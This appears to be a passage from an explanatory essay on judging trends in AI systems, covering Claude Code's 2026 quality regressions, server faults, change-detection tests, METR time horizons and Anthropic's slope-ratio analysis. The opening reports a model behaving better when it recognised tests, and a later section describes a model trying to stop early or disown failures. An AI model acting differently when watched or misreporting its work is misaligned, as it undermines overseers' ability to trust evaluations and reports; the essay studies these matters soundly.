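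With the test-related patterns weakened, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it behaved somewhat worse. The largest change was that it became more willing to help users who wanted to do harm. Deception increased slightly, with no severe cases, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. So recognizing the tests had made the model look better than it was, but only moderately.

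The early version of Mythos Preview still misbehaved less under these conditions than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any interference. The comparison favours the older models, because they kept whatever benefit they got from recognising tests. It is therefore good evidence that better recognition does not explain the whole improvement from those models to Mythos Preview. It isn't proof, because Anthropic could weaken the patterns only so far before the model's output began to break down, and the model may still have recognised some of the tests.

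## If a service got worse, did the model change?

A service can get worse while the model's weights stay the same. If Anthropic's account is right, this happened to many Claude Code users in the spring of 2026.

### What a model name leaves open

When someone types a message into a product like Claude Code, the product combines it with a system prompt, the earlier conversation and settings such as reasoning effort. It sends the result to an API, the interface through which programs use a model. The provider's servers then run the weights and return a reply. The provider can change any of these layers separately:

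| Layer | Example of a change | Does a test sent straight to the API include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Another round of fine-tuning | Yes |
| Number format | Storing the weights less precisely to save memory (quantization) | Yes |
| Servers and their software | A new compiler, or a fault in choosing machines | Yes |
| Settings | A lower default reasoning effort | Only the tester's own settings |
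| Product's system prompt | An instruction to keep replies short | No |
| Harness | Leaving out part of the earlier conversation | No |

A name such as "Opus 4.6" identifies at most the model's weights, not the system prompt it runs with. Chauvin and colleagues recount that Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered system prompts three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

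Harnesses can change daily. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of Claude Code on 17 and 18 April, so a team that records only the model's name can't tell later which harness version produced a score. A harness can also pass work to a different model. Reddit users cited in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) complained that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this was visible only in its detailed logs.

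### Three changes to Claude Code

By April 2026, some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions over Claude Code's performance, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Claude Code notified users of the change and let them choose another level, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

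On 26 March, a fault in Claude Code began discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally sends that reasoning back with each request, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, so the next request needs less processing. After an hour without activity, the copy is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that processing, Anthropic meant to drop old reasoning once, when a user returned after such a break. Instead, Claude Code dropped it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The model became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also stopped the servers from reusing their stored copies, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

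On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more. The instruction also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed it on 20 April after finding that it harmed coding quality.

Anthropic did not publish how many sessions each change affected or how much harm it did, but hypothetical numbers can show how the three changes combined. Suppose Claude Code normally succeeds at 60% of tasks. Lower effort lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points in the 80% of sessions that use the default. Lost reasoning lowers it by 15 points in the 20% of sessions that users resume after a long break. The brevity instruction lowers it by 3 points in every session, and the effects are additive.

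| Period | Changes in force | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | None | 60.0% |
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | 57.6% |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort and lost reasoning | 54.6% |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning | 57.0% |
| 10–15 April | None | 60.0% |
| 16–19 April | Brevity instruction | 57.0% |
| From 20 April | None | 60.0% |

A team that measured this average every Monday from 16 February to 6 April would get 60 three times, 57.6 three times and 54.6 twice. The fitted line falls by 0.86 points a week, with an R-squared of 0.88. This looks like gradual decline in the model, but the success rate dropped only twice and the weights never changed. If the team kept measuring on Mondays, it would probably miss the brevity instruction, which was added and removed between two Mondays.

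The average also hides large differences between users. In late March, someone who kept the default effort and often returned to old sessions would have had a success rate of 42%, while someone who chose high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Some users do return to old sessions often. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time in sessions he had left for an hour or more than in new ones. Because different users were affected at different times, the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

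According to Anthropic's dates, only the first two of the three changes overlapped, although InfoQ's headline describes the three as overlapping. Between 10 and 16 April, only people who had not yet installed the fix should have had any of these problems.

### Why testing missed the faults

Anthropic's tests did detect the effect of lower effort. Results were slightly worse at medium effort and waits were much shorter, which Anthropic judged a good trade. It later called the decision a mistake because users preferred the better results.

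Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product all missed the lost reasoning. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts each task in a new session would not detect it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

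The brevity instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure what each contributed, and compared results on a broader set of tests. Because the model, the harness and the questions stayed the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the missing line. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

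A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means 3 percentage points on a test where the model scores about 60%, and a paired comparison has about the same standard error as a single score, the drop becomes statistically significant at around 1,000 questions, and a 90% chance of detecting it requires about 2,800. Anthropic published neither the number of questions nor an error estimate. With many lines and many tests, some drops of 3% will occur by chance. A second model had a matching result, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though both models probably answered the same questions.

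Removing one line at a time can also miss some effects. If two lines would each cause the same harm without the other, removing only one of them makes no difference. The method can still reveal harm that depends on a combination of lines, because the rest of the prompt stays in place. Anthropic found that the brevity instruction caused this kind of harm, in combination with other changes to the prompt.

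All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company wrote that its API and the servers that run its models were unaffected, and that it never intentionally degrades its models. Its report does not mention weights. InfoQ states that the weights were unaffected, and Willison concludes that the models were not to blame. Both conclusions follow if Claude Code and the API used the same weights, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it. The company had a commercial interest in tracing the trouble to faults it had already fixed, but it also admitted to embarrassing mistakes and gave dates and version numbers that users can compare with their own records.

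### One team's session logs

The most detailed user records came from a complaint that Stella Laurenzo filed on GitHub in early April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her as a senior director at the chip maker AMD. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who posted the report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), under the username benvanik. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from his logs, which cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file, between 30 January and 1 April.

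| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

These figures are strong evidence that Claude Code behaved differently in these projects. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the last. Edits within a session resemble one another, which reduces the effective sample, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for a fivefold increase in the share of edits made to unread files. It is less certain that the code got worse, because reading fewer files isn't a failure in itself, but the report's other measures suggest it did. Users interrupted the model 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the last.

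The size of the trend depends heavily on where it starts. A line through all ten weekly figures for reads per edit falls by 1.4 a week. The first week contains only three days of data and has by far the highest figure, 21.8. Without that week, the line falls by only 0.5 a week.

The dates of Anthropic's three causes do not match the fall in reads per edit, although InfoQ finds that the symptoms align closely with those causes. Reads per edit were 6.3 in the week of 2 February, 3.2 in the week of 23 February and 1.6 in the week of 30 March, so about two-thirds of the drop happened before the first change in Anthropic's report, on 4 March. The fault that discarded reasoning began six days before the logs end, and the brevity instruction came after the logs end.

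Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to an earlier change as an explanation. Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason instead of working to a fixed budget. Anyone who moved to Opus 4.6 that week got different weights as well as a different way of setting how long the model reasons. Vanik did not break his figures down by model, so a change of model may account for part of the decline. But in the same discussion, Vanik wrote that he had seen shallow reasoning with adaptive thinking switched off and effort set to maximum. If he used those settings throughout, neither adaptive thinking nor the lower default effort explains his results.

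The user's work changed too. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March, the user ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and agents started by other agents made about a quarter of the requests. If one agent read a file and another edited it, the second might count as editing without reading. By the report's count, API requests grew 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The February count is probably too low, since the first period's percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls in two weeks. The increase was still large enough to make the early and late sessions hard to compare.

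The report describes a script that blocked the model when it tried to stop early or disown a failure. The script intervened 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before that. The user wrote it in response to this behaviour and added each phrase it searched for after a particular incident, so the earlier zero is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have given a fair comparison.

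Vanik's report attributes the decline to shorter reasoning. Users could no longer check this once Anthropic began to hide the reasoning in early March, but each block of reasoning carries a signature whose length closely tracks the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97), so Vanik could still estimate it. The median was about 2,200 characters in early February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after Anthropic had hidden all of it. The reasoning got shorter before it was hidden and no shorter afterwards, which agrees with Cherny's reply that the setting that hid it only affected what users could see. Reads per edit fell in the same weeks, as expected if Vanik is right, but a move to Opus 4.6 could have caused both declines.

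Vanik's report also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. Its evidence is that the median signature length varied by a factor of 8.8 between hours of the day after the reasoning was hidden, compared with 2.6 before. But the two longest hourly medians after the change are based on only 13 and 50 blocks, and without those two hours the factor is again 2.6.

Anthropic's report does not confirm that the reasoning got shorter in February or that the company rationed it. It also does not confirm Vanik's further claim that subscribers got less reasoning than API customers. Some people in the Hacker News discussion said they had noticed a similar decline when using Claude models through other companies' tools, which changes to Claude Code could not explain, but they gave no measurements. The logs are good evidence of a large change in behaviour, most of which remains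 unexplained.

### When the servers are at fault

In the summer of 2025, the problems were in the servers, so they affected API users too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Three faults overlapped in August and September.

The first, which began on 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave high probabilities to words that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

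The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the servers then choose from the most probable ones. The TPU software did parts of this calculation at different levels of precision, so the parts could rank different tokens first, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

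A fault that affects a small share of requests barely changes the average score. If misrouted requests scored 20 points lower than others and made up 0.8% of requests, the average would fall by 0.16 points. A test on which the model scores about 60% would need some 360,000 questions for that fall to be statistically significant. Even in the worst hour, the average would have fallen by only 3.2 points. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it for later messages, so that user could have experienced the full 20-point drop for a whole session. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one misrouted message.

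Anthropic acknowledged it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems customers use.

### Detecting a change without knowing its cause

Chauvin and colleagues look for changes in a service by tracking log-probabilities, without measuring quality. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. The method sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token. The probabilities contain much more information than the text, because a small change to the weights usually shifts them even when the chosen token stays the same.

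The probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process different users' requests together and may use different chips. The method therefore collects several replies from each of two periods and averages the logarithm of each token's probability within each period. The test statistic S is the average size of the difference over all k tokens:

S = (1/k) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

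Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. If three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in one period and −0.52, −1.18 and −3.40 in the other, S is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.40)/3, or about 0.15.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a difference that large. It pools the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes S for each split. If the service did not change, the real S should be typical of the values from these random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

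Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They compared methods by the chance that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. That chance was 0.915 for log-probability tracking and 0.878 for a test with 100 algebra questions, a gap well within the margin of error. Running log-probability tracking every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

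For the 189 real services, Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter rule than the permutation test. They flagged a change only if S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means the probabilities of the listed tokens shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule excluded subtle changes. They still found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the services. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 services, where about six would be expected at the average rate.

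None of the changes were confirmed. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers; two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of those said that it made changes regularly. The method can't show whether quality rose or fell, and we can only guess at the source of each change. In one case, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts numbers back into text. In another, GPT-4o shifted on Microsoft's Azure, while a dated version of GPT-4o at OpenAI showed no change over the same months. Microsoft may have changed something other than the weights, but the two services may not have run the same version.

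Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Tests on sampled text work with any service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects replies to the same prompts from two services and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If replies from different services match significantly less often than replies from the same service, the test reports a difference. It can compare a commercial host with the tester's own copy of an open model, or one service on two dates.

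Text carries less information, so tests that use it need more of it and miss more changes. In Chauvin and colleagues' comparison, the text test scored 0.670, against 0.5 for guessing. Cai, Shi and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that the test detected quantization of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. They also measured large differences between copies of the same model, which they attribute to differences in the software that runs it. These differences are real changes for someone who only wants the same output as last month, even though they would be false alarms in a test of whether a host swapped the model.

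*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper text test that uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At the minimum temperature, most prompts always produce the same token, but a nearly tied prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. The method finds these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text test, and the researchers tried it on 131 services.

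None of these methods would have detected the Claude Code faults of 2026 if it had tested only Anthropic's API. A one-token request to the API doesn't include Claude Code's system prompt, its default effort or an old conversation with the reasoning removed.

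## What does a steeper line across successive models show?

Successive models differ, so a rising line across them needs less justification than a rising line for one service. Developers and forecasters argue mostly about whether progress has sped up, and whether AI systems have begun to cause this by helping to build their successors. A change in slope is harder to establish than a rise, because it depends on the few newest models, which are also the hardest to measure.

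### How METR turns task results into a point

Every point in METR's series of time horizons is itself the result of a fit. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person one second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the others it relies on estimates. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

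chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and METR estimates h and β for each model. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6 would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

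METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. On this scale every doubling has the same height, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and

doubling time = log 2 / slope

The same growth would curve upwards on a linear axis of hours even if the doubling time never changed. In METR's case, a steeper line therefore means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

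The estimate for any single model is rough. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's lead researchers, writing for METR, admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

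### The same models on new tasks

In January 2026, METR changed its tasks and measured some of its old models again. It removed 15 of its 170 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
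| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models were the same, but the older ones now had shorter horizons and the newer ones had longer horizons, so the line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means 26% more doublings a year. A horizon would grow 6.9-fold in a year at the new rate, compared with 4.6-fold at the old rate. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

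Some of the change may come from which models METR included, since the two lines are fitted to overlapping but different sets, with fewer models in the new one. But the estimates for models in both sets also changed. From the March version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new. METR attributes little of the change to the new software platform and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

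The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while 155 of the 228 tasks were in the old suite, in original or revised form. Replacing about a third of the tasks moved the estimate almost to the edge of the range for replacing all of them.

The long-run doubling time, measured from 2019, stayed at about 196 days. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it kept their old estimates, which held the early end of the line in place. The longer series also covers more doublings, so an error of a given size changes its slope less.

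The METR researcher relies on this length to defend the trend, arguing that the slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is 12.6 doublings above 3 seconds and 15.2 above 0.5 seconds. On a line through only those two models, the choice of GPT-2 value would change the doubling time by about a sixth, and the models in between reduce the effect further. The defence works for the long-run rise but not for the recent speed-up, which is measured over far fewer doublings.

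### Corrections that fall on the newest models

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly penalised large values of β, a technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks, so few results show where its curve should drop to 50%, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, which fails at most tasks, a shallower curve tends to cross 50% at a shorter length. The mistake therefore made the trend across models too steep. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the doubling times of 131 and 89 days date from before the correction.

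Other reasonable changes to the method also mainly affect the newest models. METR replaced the logistic curve with about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures can push the 50% point of METR's own curve towards longer tasks, as Opus 4.6's results on short tasks showed. The alternatives lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR also compared how well the curves predicted results on each family of tasks when that family was left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best, so estimating a separate β for each model probably adds more noise than information.

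The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates come within a factor of 4. In noisy data the most extreme values are usually partly due to error, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures. Adjusting for this might cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but it hardly changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.

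From the March version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% would remove 0.7 of a doubling, less than a tenth of the rise. The same cut would remove two-fifths of the rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which was only about 1.7 doublings. The METR researcher says a colleague has a similar worry about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates for the rest could distort the trend for that year.

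The suite has since become too limited to measure the longest time horizons, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR also warns readers not to treat the list as complete. As of the May 2026 update, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 had no published horizon.

### Growth curves that agree about the past

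An exponential fits METR's points from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data would give very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to forecast with such a curve, but they do not rule out a ceiling.

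Suppose that horizons have a ceiling ten times higher than the latest value, and that they approach it along the usual S-shaped curve:

horizon = E / (1 + E / K)

where E is the value on a pure exponential and K is the ceiling. When E is a tenth of K, the horizon is only 9% below the exponential, far too little to notice given the width of METR's intervals. With a doubling time of 131 days, the two curves would be almost sixfold apart two years later. The same difficulty arises with curves that bend upwards. On the models released since 2023, a steady exponential, two accelerating curves and a levelling one fit about equally well, and they disagree strongly about the years ahead. The choice among them comes mostly from what the analyst believed beforehand.

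### How one score bends a line

Analysts often test for a speed-up by choosing a breakpoint, fitting one line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. With few points, the last score can determine whether the ratio shows a speed-up.

Take seven successive models, released at equal intervals, with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. Let the model at the breakpoint belong to both parts, and fit each part separately by least squares:

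| Breakpoint | Late scores | Early slope | Late slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth model | 5, 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fifth model | 4, 5, 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth model | 3, 4, 5, 8 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Nothing unusual happened at the fourth, fifth or sixth model. If the last score is Δ points above a line of slope s, and the late part contains m models, then

late slope = s + 6Δ / (m(m + 1))

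The ratio shrinks quickly as the late part gets longer, because more ordinary scores dilute the exceptional one. A more stable description of the same data, which holds whichever breakpoint the analyst picks, is that the last model scored 2 points above the old line, a level the line would have reached two intervals later.

One high score is also not enough to tell a jump from a faster pace. The eighth model would score 9 if the scores had jumped once and then resumed their old pace, or 11 if the pace had risen to 3 points per interval. Even after a score of 9, the ratio would falsely suggest a faster pace for a while. With the breakpoint at the sixth model, the late scores would be 5, 8 and 9, and the ratio would still be 2, although the latest gain was back to 1.

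### Anthropic's slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in April 2026. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI dramatically accelerates AI research, which roughly means compressing two years of progress into one. So the company needed to know whether its models were improving faster than before, and if so, why.

A single test could not answer this, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which Epoch AI combines many tests into one number. The index uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that places people and questions on a common scale. In its usual form,

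expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The program estimates all of these together from a large table of results. Two models do not need to have taken the same tests, provided that others link them. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, but few results connected the internal tests with the public ones.

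The scale is least reliable at the top. Under this formula, a rise from 95% to 97% on a test implies almost seven times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 52%. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so small differences near the maximum strongly affected its position. Anthropic considers the choice of tests its greatest uncertainty. Another reasonable selection could have made the model look more or less exceptional.

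Anthropic fitted its lines only to models that set a new record on the index, each at its best setting for reasoning and effort. This suits a study of the most capable systems, but each record is higher than the last even if capability has not improved. If ten models were equally capable and Anthropic measured each with an error of 2 points, about three of them would set a record, and the last record would be about 3 points too high. Most of that false rise would come early in the series, so it would not bend the line upwards. Choosing the best setting could bend the line upwards if newer models offer more settings, because it inflates a model's score in the same way as publishing the best of several runs.

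The test used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as a breakpoint. At Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. At Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The choice of breakpoint therefore determined whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Publishing the whole range was good practice, since a company that wanted to play down the result could have published only the lowest ratio.

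Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.7 gives a steadier figure. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line through the eight earlier record-setters, which rose by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of the old trend. That is a large lead, but it sounds less dramatic than a 4.3-fold acceleration, which rests on two models released about two months apart.

The published error bars may be too short. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the tests, and took the middle 95% of the results. Any two of these subsets share most of their tests, so the results vary less than they would with new tests. For a simple average, the spread across such subsets is half the standard error (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5). If the index behaves roughly like an average and Anthropic did not correct for this, the intervals should be about twice as wide.

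Anthropic also removed groups of tests and models to see whether the ratio survived. It calls the ratio relatively stable in one place, but elsewhere says the size of the bend varied significantly with such changes. It then refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is the right check, but the system card gives no figures for the result. Outsiders could not easily repeat it, because Anthropic at first published the index only as a chart. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart.

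### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic accepted that its trend line had become steeper but denied that AI had doubled the pace of its research. It gave four reasons, which it described as independent.

The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the gains Anthropic could identify. Anthropic concluded that human research had produced those gains without significant help from the models of the time. Outsiders cannot check this because the company withheld the details as sensitive, although it told external reviewers more. Interviews about particular advances could also miss small amounts of AI help across a lot of routine work, which nobody would name as the source of a breakthrough.

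Anthropic also argued that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the help earlier models gave in building it, not how much Mythos Preview will speed up development of the next model. This is correct, and a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it does not show that AI played no part. If earlier models had doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold sooner than it thought.

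The argument from productivity is easier to test. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic replied that research also needs computing power to test ideas, so making researchers faster does not speed up progress by the same factor. It estimated that the overall multiplier was below 2, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40-fold. Suppose an uplift of u multiplies the pace by u^ε. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold uplift, then ε is log 2 / log 40, or 0.19, and a fourfold uplift multiplies the pace by 1.3. If ε were 0.5, a fourfold uplift would double the pace. Anthropic did not state which value it used, so readers cannot tell how safely the multiplier falls below 2.

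The survey was about Mythos Preview, which was not available during most of the work that led to the bend. It still indirectly supports Anthropic's position, since older and weaker models presumably helped less. In comments that Anthropic published in September, METR suspected that staff had overestimated their productivity gain, which would make a doubling even less likely. METR had not examined Anthropic's method.

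Finally, Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than first reported, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had introduced a bias by following up only the positive claims. Checking those can only lower the estimate of what AI contributed, and would not turn up contributions that nobody had noticed. These claims, too, were made after the model existed.

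So three of the four reasons are mainly about what Mythos Preview might do next. Anthropic's case for what caused the bend rests largely on the interviews. Its conclusion is plausible, given how much weaker the earlier models were, but there is little public evidence for it.

### The models after Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and scored about 1 point above the old line, within the margin of error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its larger size. If he is right, the line bends because Anthropic added a larger class of model that scored higher, while the Opus class continued at its usual pace. Opus 4.8, released in May, was also on the old line, and Anthropic judged that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

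Neither Opus model changed the slope ratio, because the calculation counts only models that set a record, and neither did. Mythos Preview was five months ahead of the old line, so any model on that line during the next five months would fall short of the record and be left out. This is a weakness of the method, because evidence that progress was continuing at its old pace could not lower the ratio.

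Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, which complicated the explanation by size. Its estimate of 162.1 was the highest so far, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, which made it a record under Anthropic's stated rule. But the company treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and left the ratios unchanged, because the two scores were statistically indistinguishable. Counting Opus 5 would most likely have lowered the late slope, since it added less than a point in about six weeks, so leaving it out probably did not make Anthropic look better.

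These scores also moved without any change in the models. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models and tests, as it did for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September:

| Model | July fit | September fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 162.0 |

The September fit, which puts all three models on one scale, shows a steady rise. Plotting each model's first score from this table would instead suggest that progress had stopped with Opus 5. A trend in an index like this one therefore has to be based on scores from a single fit.

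By September, Anthropic had changed its interpretation. It now thought Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the whole line, after which progress resumed at its old pace. The September scores give this some support. Mythos 5.1 came about twelve weeks after Mythos 5 and scored 2.5 points higher. Over twelve weeks, the old pace of 13.6 points a year would add 3.1 points, while the two accelerated paces would add 6.6 and 15.6.

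If the published intervals are accurate and the two models' errors are independent, the difference between the models has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Shared tests would make that error smaller, but it could be larger because the method used to draw the intervals may make them too narrow. Either way, an increase of 2.5 points is good evidence against a lasting pace of 67 points a year, but it cannot distinguish the old pace from one 1.86 times as fast. Anthropic will need several more models to tell those two paces apart.

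A general index can also hide a speed-up in one field. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and the model's result in a contest to train a small language model quickly was consistent with skills that matter for AI research growing faster than the trend. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for tasks like this one.

Anthropic regards its index mainly as a way to rule out acceleration. The company argued in April that if general capability is not improving faster than before, AI cannot be speeding it up. But AI can contribute a lot even when the slope is constant, if progress would otherwise have slowed, for example because the easier improvements had run out. Anthropic wrote in September that using its recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress. If that rate would have fallen by half without them, AI had already doubled the pace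 of Anthropic's research without changing the slope.

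## What makes a trend good evidence of change?

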